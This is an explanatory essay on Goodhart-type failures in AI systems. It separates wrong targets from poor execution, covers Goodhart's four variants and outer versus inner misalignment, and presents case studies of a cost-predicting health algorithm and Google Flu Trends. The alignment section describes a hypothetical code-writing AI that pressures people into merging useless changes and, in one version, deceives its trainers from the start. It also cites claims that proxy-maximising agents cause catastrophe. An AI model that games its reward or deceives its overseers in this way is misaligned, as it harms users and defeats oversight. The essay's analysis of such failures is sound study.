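# Wrong Target or Poor Execution: Goodhart-Type Failures in AI Systems

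## Wrong target and poor execution, and how the two are defined

Most AI systems learn or search by raising or lowering a number. A spam filter learns to misfile fewer messages, a game-playing agent learns to collect more points, and a chatbot learns to earn higher ratings from the people who judge its answers. The number usually stands in for something harder to measure, so a system can fail its purpose either by scoring badly on a suitable number or by scoring well on an unsuitable one. A system may score badly because it had too little data or too weak a search, or because the world changed after training. Writers on AI usually discuss poor scores as error, overfitting or robustness problems, and unsuitable numbers under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The two failures need different repairs. More data, computing power and search help a system that does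 badly at a good target, but they may do harm when the target is bad.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Manheim expects this rule to produce questions that get in the way of learning. Learning is the goal, which is what the people who build or use a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. The number of questions is the target, the measurable quantity on which somebody trains, selects or scores. It is also a proxy, a target that stands in for a goal and correlates with it, as the number of questions did at first. Optimisation is whatever drives the target up, here the students' efforts to get a better grade, and optimisation pressure is how hard it drives.

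The target of a predictive machine learning model is a set of labels, the recorded outcomes it learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the target is a reward, a number the agent is trained to maximize.

Targets and execution can each be good or bad, which makes four combinations. Both are good if the teacher sets a well-made exam on the material and the students prepare for it properly. If the students revise badly for the same exam, only the execution is bad. If the teacher instead counts the questions students ask, and they ask forty an hour, the execution is excellent but the target is bad. Both are bad if the teacher counts questions but most of the class is too shy or too bored to respond. Lessons then change little, so the bad target does little damage.

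### Splitting the loss in two

"Good" and "bad" are matters of degree, and a small piece of algebra makes them precise. Suppose a system has to settle on one option out of many: a plan, a translation, a set of model weights. Let G(x) be the value of option x by the goal, and M(x) its score on the target. Let g be the best option by the goal, m the best option by the target, and s the option that the system actually delivers. Adding and subtracting G(m) gives

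G(g) − G(s) = [G(g) − G(m)] + [G(m) − G(s)].

The left-hand side is the users' total loss, measured by their own goal, compared with the best available option. The first bracket is the target error, which is the loss that would remain if the system optimised the target perfectly. It cannot be negative, since no option has a higher G than g. It is zero whenever the target and the goal share the same top option, even if the target ranks all the other options in the wrong order.

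The second bracket is the loss on the goal, G, from optimising the target, M, imperfectly. It is often positive, but it can be negative, because m is the best option by M and another option may score higher on G. If the system picks such an option, the imperfection has helped. The bracket therefore needs a different name from execution error, which is the shortfall on the target itself, M(m) − M(s), and can never be negative.

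Some made-up numbers show the reversal. A student can adopt one of three habits for the term:

| Habit | Learning (goal) | Questions asked | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads ahead, asks when stuck | 10 | 4 | 90 |
| B: asks about every new point | 7 | 9 | 70 |
| C: reads out a list of filler questions | 2 | 12 | 30 |

Suppose first that the teacher grades by questions asked. Habit A is best for learning and habit C is best by the count, so the target error is 10 − 2 = 8. A student who searches thoroughly for a good grade finds C, has no execution error, and loses the full 8. A less thorough student never thinks of C and settles on B. Her execution error is 12 − 9 = 3 questions. The second bracket is 2 − 7 = −5, so her total loss is 8 − 5 = 3, and she learns more than the thorough student despite being the weaker optimiser.

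Now suppose the teacher grades by the exam. Habit A ranks first on both scales, so the target error is zero. A student who settles on B loses 0 + (10 − 7) = 3. Her behaviour and loss are the same as under the question count, but the diagnosis is the opposite. A more determined search would now lead her to A and eliminate the loss, whereas under the question count it would lead her to C and raise the loss from 3 to 8.

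The identity does not measure anything by itself. Someone has to supply G, which is hard to observe (otherwise it would have been the target), so in practice people substitute a slower or more expensive measure that they trust more than the target. People usually don't know m either, because no one can search every option. Andrew Ng's Optimization Verification test avoids the need for m by checking whether a known better output scores higher on the target than the system's own output.

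The reversal extends beyond the three-row example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for agents that maximise a proxy reward. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it brings about catastrophe. But however few bits the designers can convey, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent performs better than the contemporary level. The paper calls this second half "Goldilocks' Law", and treats tighter constraints and lower optimisation pressure as the same thing. The law guarantees only that such a proxy exists. The proxy a particular developer has chosen may not be one, and the right amount of constraint has to be found by other means.

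### The standard split of excess risk

Machine learning has its own way of dividing up a system's shortfall, which readers can easily mistake for the division into target and execution. Its usual form comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, in which Bottou and Bousquet study models that learn from pairs of inputs and outputs. A loss function measures the discrepancy between the predicted output and the real one. The expected risk is the average loss over the whole population of cases, and the empirical risk is the average over the training examples. Textbooks already divided the gap between the expected risk and its lowest possible value into two parts, and Bottou and Bousquet added a third for training that stops before it has minimized the empirical risk.

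Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, restate the split so that it covers reinforcement learning and other kinds of training as well. Write L(f) for the loss of model f over the population of situations that it will meet after deployment. Four models matter:

- f\*, the best function of any kind;
- f_class, the best function that the chosen type of model can represent;
- f_data, the function of that type that does best on the training data;
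- f_out, the model that training actually returns.

Then

L(f_out) − L(f\*) = [L(f_class) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_out) − L(f_data)].

The brackets are, in order, approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. Take a model that predicts how many questions each student will ask. If the true pattern is a curve and the model can fit only straight lines, the resulting loss is approximation error. If the training data cover thirty students from one school, the loss from generalising too far is estimation error. Loss from a difference between the training data and the conditions after deployment is also estimation error. If the developers stop training early to save money, the resulting loss is optimisation error.

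Each bracket is a difference between two values of L, which is the target, so none of the three terms measures whether the target is wrong. A model that predicts every student's question count exactly has zero excess risk, regardless of how asking questions relates to learning. Maier and colleagues state formally that a bound on the excess risk does not carry over to the goal, and that the loss by the goal can be arbitrarily large even when the model is nearly optimal on L. The three terms together make up execution error, and their sum does not include target error.

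Maier and colleagues mark all three terms in their restatement as nonnegative, but the optimisation term can be negative. The approximation and estimation terms are nonnegative by definition. However, f_data has the lowest loss on the training sample, and it may have a higher loss over the population than a model from a run that stopped short. This error doesn't affect their main argument, because the total still cannot be negative. A negative optimisation term has the same structure as the toy example, with the quirks of a small sample in place of filler questions. The training loss is a proxy for the population loss, and minimising it too far can raise the population loss. Maier and colleagues come close to this point when they describe estimation error as a second source of misspecification.

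Bottou and Bousquet give a separate reason to tolerate loose optimisation. When computing time is the main constraint, a rough method leaves time to process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic algorithms, which update the model from one random example at a time, were the worst at optimisation but performed best on new data, which is the target.

Held-out testing and calibration, two routine checks on a trained model, both compare predictions with labels, so neither can reveal that a label was badly chosen. A held-out test estimates L(f_out) by scoring the model on examples that the developers kept out of training. A model is well calibrated at a predicted value if the cases that received that prediction have the same average recorded outcome. For example, if a model predicts ten questions for each of a hundred students, and they ask ten on average, it is well calibrated at ten.

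### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart observed that statistical relationships used in monetary policy broke down after the authorities began to rely on them. In his own recollection, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that policymakers had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked as a humorous aside that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in its more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Her version is more sweeping than the original, which describes only a tendency.

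Neither wording explains why the relationship collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms for the collapse. In the paper's basic model, a decision-maker cannot observe the goal G, so they set a threshold on the proxy M and accept only states of the world that score above it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting for high M also selects for high error. Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates this with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height does help, but the essay puts the best player at 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a candidate who scores 4 on M has an expected G of 2, because on average half of the score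 is error. The proxy overstates the goal by more as scores rise, but the top scorer still has the highest expected G. The essay therefore calls this variant the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid.

With extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives an abstract case in which the outcome depends on how hard one searches. Points scatter around a centre, with target and goal positively correlated, but no point can lie outside a large circle. Among a few randomly drawn points, the one with the highest target value tends to be above average on the goal too. Drawing more points improves both at first. With enough draws, however, the circle's boundary determines which point wins, and the correlation no longer matters. The winner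 then lies at the very edge of the circle in the target's direction, where the goal value is only average.

Causal Goodhart requires somebody to act on the system. A target may correlate with a goal because the goal causes the target, or because both have a common cause. A person who raises the target by another route does not change the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher raises students' grades by changing them, without the students learning anything.

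Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The teacher's question count is another example, because the students want grades while the teacher wants them to learn.

Regressional and extremal effects arise from selection alone, that is, from choosing among existing options by their scores. A regressional gap opens with even the mildest selection and widens steadily as selection gets stronger, while an extremal failure appears only when selection is strong enough to reach unusual cases. Causal failures depend on intervention, which can be of any strength, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones. According to *Goodhart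 Taxonomy*, causal failures can be recognised because the problem disappears if one picks a case that already has a high target value instead of producing the high value. A developer who chooses between finished algorithms by their results on random test inputs is therefore safe from the causal variant, since the choice does not change how the algorithms perform. The adversarial variant does not need strong optimisation either. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent who knows the decision-maker's metric needs only weak selection to divert that metric to the agent's own ends.

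Two mathematical papers show that the amount of harm that follows varies a great deal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the discrepancy M − G and how the correlation between target and goal changes as the target is optimised more intensely. Further optimisation is useless for the goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one, which corresponds to the second bracket turning negative in the toy example. The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A top score mostly reflects the goal if they are rare compared with very large values of the goal, and mostly reflects the discrepancy if they are common. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the earlier assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and distinguish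 a benign case in which optimising the target remains useful.

Maier and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from this work. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the target leaves unconstrained. This argument is hard to test because, by their own account, no one can write the goal down in mathematical terms, so no one can observe the tail of the discrepancy. They also acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, so their claim about the default is a judgement about what is likely and does not follow from the theorems.

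### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, make roughly the same distinction under other names. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats training as a search for a model that scores well on some loss or reward, called the base objective. The resulting model may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally for actions that score high on an objective represented inside it, which nobody wrote down. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the model's internal one.

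Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and training cannot favor one over the other. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may go just as reliably to the red objects and earn nothing. The reward was right throughout, so there is no target error, and all of the loss comes from execution.

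Outer misalignment corresponds closely to target error. Inner misalignment, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, is narrower than execution error, because a clumsy agent that keeps bumping into walls fails at its target without pursuing a different one. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* treats the clumsy agent as a separate case, one of four possible outcomes when a trained agent is placed in a new environment. The agent may be incompetent, or it may be competent and behave desirably. If it is competent but behaves undesirably, the essay calls this an outer failure when the agent still earns a high reward, and an inner failure, or goal misgeneralisation, when it earns a low one. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more broadly, for the whole gap between the trained model and the best possible one, including incompetence.

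Newer documents tend to use different terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralisation to an incomplete specification and "specification gaming" to an incorrect one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a bad target and bad execution can occur together, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalise badly from it.

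Wrong targets and poor execution are hard to tell apart when nobody has settled what the target is. The essay *Pop quiz* imagines an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed code changes) and earns a reward whenever a programmer merges one. During training the programmers always judge correctly, so the training data fit two possible targets equally well: how well a change implements the desired feature, and the probability that a programmer merges it. Once deployed, the system forces people to spend their days merging useless changes. The misalignment is inner if the target was the first, since the system is failing at it, and outer if the target was the second, since the system is doing very well at it.

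In an informal poll for the essay, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified this scenario and a second version in which the system had been deceiving its trainers from the start. A majority called the first version outer misalignment and almost everyone called the second inner, even though the second only adds a detail to the first. The poll was small, and the essay notes that people changed their minds quickly on discussion. The essay recommends that researchers stop sorting arbitrary failures this way, but accepts that cases with a programmed reward sort cleanly, because the program determines what the reward would be even in situations that never came up in training. The split into target error and execution error likewise requires M to have a value for every option, including those that never came up in training, before there is any m to compare with g or s.

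## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's medical care would cost in the following year, and it did so well. Its target is not in dispute, because cost is a column in a database. But the health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

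Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outside researchers can only guess why a disparity arises. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health records, so they could check how well the algorithm predicted its label and, separately, whether the label suited the purpose.

### The programme and the score

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex conditions care from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so a health system would ideally give them to the patients who would benefit most. To identify those patients, it would have to estimate how each person would fare with and without the programme, which is a hard problem in causal inference. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit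 most, so they only have to predict future needs.

But no dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) explained in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee. The developers instead chose future health-care costs, which insurers do record. Cost is therefore a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit.

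In the health system the researchers studied, the algorithm scored patients from their insurance claims for the previous year. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help.

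The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black patients (11,929 patient-years) and 43,539 White patients (88,080 patient-years) who received primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply risk-prediction tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

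### Equal costs and unequal illness

The label was a patient's total medical spending in the year after the claims data ended. To check the predictions, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the actual costs of Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was well calibrated for both groups. If anything, the differences of 3% to 4% suggest that it slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

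Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. Cruder comparisons that ignored this difference would also have looked reassuring, and might even have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm marked for automatic enrolment, and they cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540.

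The researchers found the disparity by comparing how ill patients with the same score were, instead of how much their care cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Since a count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Extrapolating from earlier clinical trials and long-term studies rather than counting deaths in the sample, the researchers estimated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in overall mortality and the HbA1c gap implies a 30% difference.

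The programme could have distorted the comparison, because it was meant to improve the health of patients with high scores. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks for this and ruled out a large effect.

Costs were equal despite unequal illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. The system also spent less on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

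Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that come with poverty, such as distance, transport, and the demands of jobs and childcare. They also point to discrimination, distrust of the health-care system, and the relationship between doctor and patient. One trial they cite randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Those with a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care.

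Even an algorithm that predicted next year's costs perfectly would, on average, have given Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Mullainathan (2021), one of the study's authors, summarized this in slides for a talk as "accurate utilization prediction = biased health prediction".

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) goes further and claims that cost would have passed a conventional validity check. This is true of checks against cost or the use of care, but the comparison that exposed the problem was also an ordinary calibration check, with illness instead of cost as the outcome. Having the health records needed to run it was unusual.

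### Training the same model on three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the effect of the label directly. They used the hospital's data to train three new models in the same way, without race as an input. The first predicted total costs for the year, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted illness, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on a random two-thirds of the data and reported results only from the remaining third.

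For each model, the researchers calculated the share of each outcome accounted for by patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
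| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. The data, inputs and training method were the same, so the differences between the rows come from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues call the three models "notably similar" in how well they concentrate costs and illness, but stress that the racial make-up of the group varied much more. The Black share was nearly twice as high with the illness model as with the cost model.

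With the same number of places, the illness model captured about 41% more of the chronic conditions than the cost model did, so "notably similar" understates the difference in the illness column. Cost was therefore a worse guide to illness across all patients, in addition to its effect on Black patients. But a developer who looked only at the total-costs column would rank the illness model last.

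Obermeyer and colleagues call this form of target error label choice bias. They define it as the difference between an unobservable ideal prediction and the prediction of an algorithm trained on an observed label. The table measures this bias only roughly, because none of the three models is the best possible predictor of its own label and the count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for the goal.

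The paper's abstract reports a larger change in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained algorithm. The simulation started with the patients the original algorithm had placed above the 97th percentile. The researchers compared White patients above the threshold with Black patients below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

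The simulated figure of 46.5% is higher than the illness model's 26.7% for at least two reasons. The simulation used patients' recorded health for the year, whereas a working algorithm has to predict it from the previous year's data. The simulation also replaced White patients only with Black ones, so sick White patients below the threshold stayed out. The starting points differ too, since the simulation began from the commercial algorithm's 17.7%, while the illness model is compared with the 14.1% of a cost model trained on the hospital's own data. The rise to 46.5% shows how large the disparity in illness was, but a health system that changes its label should not expect to reach that share. Mullainathan's slides label the rounded figures 18% "today" and 47% "without bias", which makes them easy to misread as a forecast.

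After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost predictions, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The new label still included cost, so a health system could remove most of the disparity without giving up cost prediction altogether.

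None of this required a new training method or a rule forcing the scores to meet a statistical definition of fairness. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular rules of that kind often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

### Why the developers chose cost, and how the company replied

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a vague concept, such as health needs, into a variable that a dataset contains. Cost is a reasonable choice. Insurance claims record it accurately for everyone, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Sicker patients need and receive more care on average. The programmes are also partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly have the most to gain. The choice was also normal for the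 industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have built similar tools.

But the savings argument supports a narrower label than total cost. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management works mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Someone who mainly wants to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, that label raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

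The paper does not name the manufacturer, but a news report archived in the AI Incident Database identifies it as Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many data elements meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. UnitedHealth Group added, in a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study's figures support this, but the researchers had not alleged poor execution.

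Optum's point about doctors is more substantial, and the study contains evidence on it. About 1.3% of the observations in the sample were of people who enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of these were Black. The researchers compared this with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

- Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the enrolment rates actually seen for those scores, gave a Black share of 18.3%.
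- Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores gave 26.9%.
- Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs, regardless of the original score, gave 17.2%.
- Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of the original score, gave 29.2%.

Doctors therefore changed who enrolled only slightly compared with random selection among patients with the same scores. The patients who enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, while the same number of patients chosen for having the worst predicted health would have accounted for 7.6%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors outside their control, such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance had been continuous. Still, the doctors' involvement corrected little of the disparity in this hospital.

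### Adding information to the cost model

When the label is wrong, giving a model more inputs can make the damage worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict future costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to approximate the statistical relationships in the confidential records. The larger model had 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the smaller had only the 128 that describe current health.

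They then counted how many high-need patients each model would enrol, defining high-need as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

A theorem in the same paper shows how this can happen. Let M be cost and G illness, with both on a common scale. Let f be the best prediction of M from the smaller set of inputs, and F the best prediction of M from the larger set. Writing E for the average over all patients, the theorem says that

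E[(F − G)²] − E[(f − G)²] = V − 2C.

The left-hand side is the increase in squared error on illness when the model receives the extra inputs. V, which cannot be negative, is the reduction in squared error on cost. C is the average covariance between F and G among patients with the same values for the smaller set of inputs. C measures how far the extra inputs move the prediction in the right direction for illness.

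If cost and illness were the same, C would equal V, and the extra inputs would reduce the error on illness by V. If the extra inputs help predict cost but are unrelated to illness among patients with the same current health, C is zero, and the error on illness rises by as much as the error on cost falls, which is V. In general, the extra inputs increase the error on illness whenever C is less than half of V.

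Past spending is a plausible example. Two patients may have the same current illnesses, but one lives near a specialist clinic and spent more last year. The smaller model gives them the same score. The larger model correctly predicts that the patient near the clinic will spend more next year too, so it ranks her higher even though she is no sicker.

In the theorem, f and F are both the best predictions that their inputs allow, with no error from limited data or training, so overfitting cannot explain the result. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs would generally help if cost differed from illness only by independent noise, so the harm depends on a systematic gap between the two, such as one caused by unequal access to care. The theorem concerns squared error, whereas the experiment counted high-need patients, so the theorem explains the experimental result but does not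 strictly imply it. Developers can compute V from the label, but to compute C they need data on illness or an assumption about it.

### Illness as a proxy for benefit

An algorithm that predicts illness instead of cost still uses a substitute for the programme's goal, which is to help people. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems only assume that the neediest patients benefit most. Someone with six advanced conditions that nurses can do little about may gain less than someone with two conditions who keeps missing appointments. Testing the assumption would require something like a randomised trial comparing eligible patients who receive a place with those who do not. The study shows that the illness model was better than the cost model at finding sick patients, but not that an illness label would lead to the greatest total benefit from the programme.

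Recorded illness is also an imperfect measure of actual illness. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify these errors. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources as well as disease.

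In the hospital sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 compared with 4.94, despite being sicker. Doctors may therefore have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the true gap in illness was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions compared with 3.8. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, but they also exist only for patients who have had the test. A model trained on diagnoses could repeat a weaker form of the same error by giving low scores to people whose illnesses nobody has recorded.

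### Regulators, vendors and insurers after 2019

On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared, the heads of New York State's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive. They called on the company to show that the algorithm, sold as Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes them as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". They correctly identified the label as the problem, writing that an algorithm that relies on historic spending puts White patients first because they have had better access to care. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to executives at major insurers, and Obermeyer later told Wyden's committee that he believed the senators' letters had a great impact.

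Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its diagnosis-based risk models for Medicare patients using a definition of racial bias from the study, and reported no indication of it. The result suggests that the disparity is not inevitable in risk scoring, although Milliman was testing its own products. UnitedHealth Group's *ESG Report* describes general measures against bias in its AI systems, including processes under development that might suspend or delay a release.

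Guidance for developers and regulators began to include scrutiny of the label itself. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) starts with the questions of what problem the algorithm is meant to solve and what information an ideal algorithm would provide. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, proposes that regulators judge algorithms by whether they predict their ideal target accurately and equitably. This kind of audit needs only the scores and a measure of the ideal target, so companies would not have to reveal how their algorithms work.

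Use of the algorithms changed less than the guidance did. In Senate testimony in February 2024, more than four years after the study, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", and that many vendors still described cost predictors as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He recommended that Medicare, Medicaid and other public programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers disclose what the output predicts, and that the programmes test its accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Developers could still sell models that predict cost, but would have to label them as cost predictors.

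## Google Flu Trends, a reasonable target predicted badly

Unlike the health-care algorithm, which predicted an unsuitable label well, Google Flu Trends had a suitable target but predicted it badly. Google ran this free online service from November 2008 to August 2015, using people's search queries to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Its US estimates missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and were almost always too high between 2011 and 2013.

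### The target and the search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from health-care providers on how many of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. It publishes the figure as a percentage of all visits, usually one to two weeks later. Health officials want it sooner so they can arrange extra vaccine or prepare for a surge of patients. Google's target was the CDC's percentage, which it aimed to estimate within about a day.

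Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. Let I be the share of doctor visits in a region that are for influenza-like illness in a given week, and Q the share of Google searches there that are related to flu. The model is

ln[I/(1 − I)] = α · ln[Q/(1 − Q)] + error,

where α is a single coefficient fitted to past data. The estimate therefore rises and falls with one number, the flu-related share of searches.

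The harder task was deciding which searches to count, which the team did by statistical fit rather than by meaning. They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and tested how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures in each of nine regions, using weeks left out of the fitting. This required fitting 450 million models. They then ranked the queries by average correlation and combined them from the top down until adding more stopped improving the fit, at 45 queries.

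All 45 queries concerned flu or a related topic, such as flu complications, cold remedies or antibiotics. Of the next 55 in the ranking, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. When the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", the fit dropped steeply.

The final model had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the data used to fit it, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that the team had held out. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and said the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

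### Two failures in opposite directions

Swine flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the normal flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data. Nationally, influenza-like illness peaked that spring at 2.7% of visits, but Google's estimate was 1.5%, below the level expected without an epidemic. In New York City, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state was 1.4%.

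Google replaced the American model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries and included the spring wave in its training data. The new model tracked the larger autumn wave well at the national level but later began to overshoot. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the 2011–12 season, they exceeded the actual level by more than 50%.

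In 2012–13 the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1% in the last week of December. Google's peaked three weeks later, when real flu activity was already falling. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* gives that week's figures as 10.56% from Google and 4.52% from the CDC.

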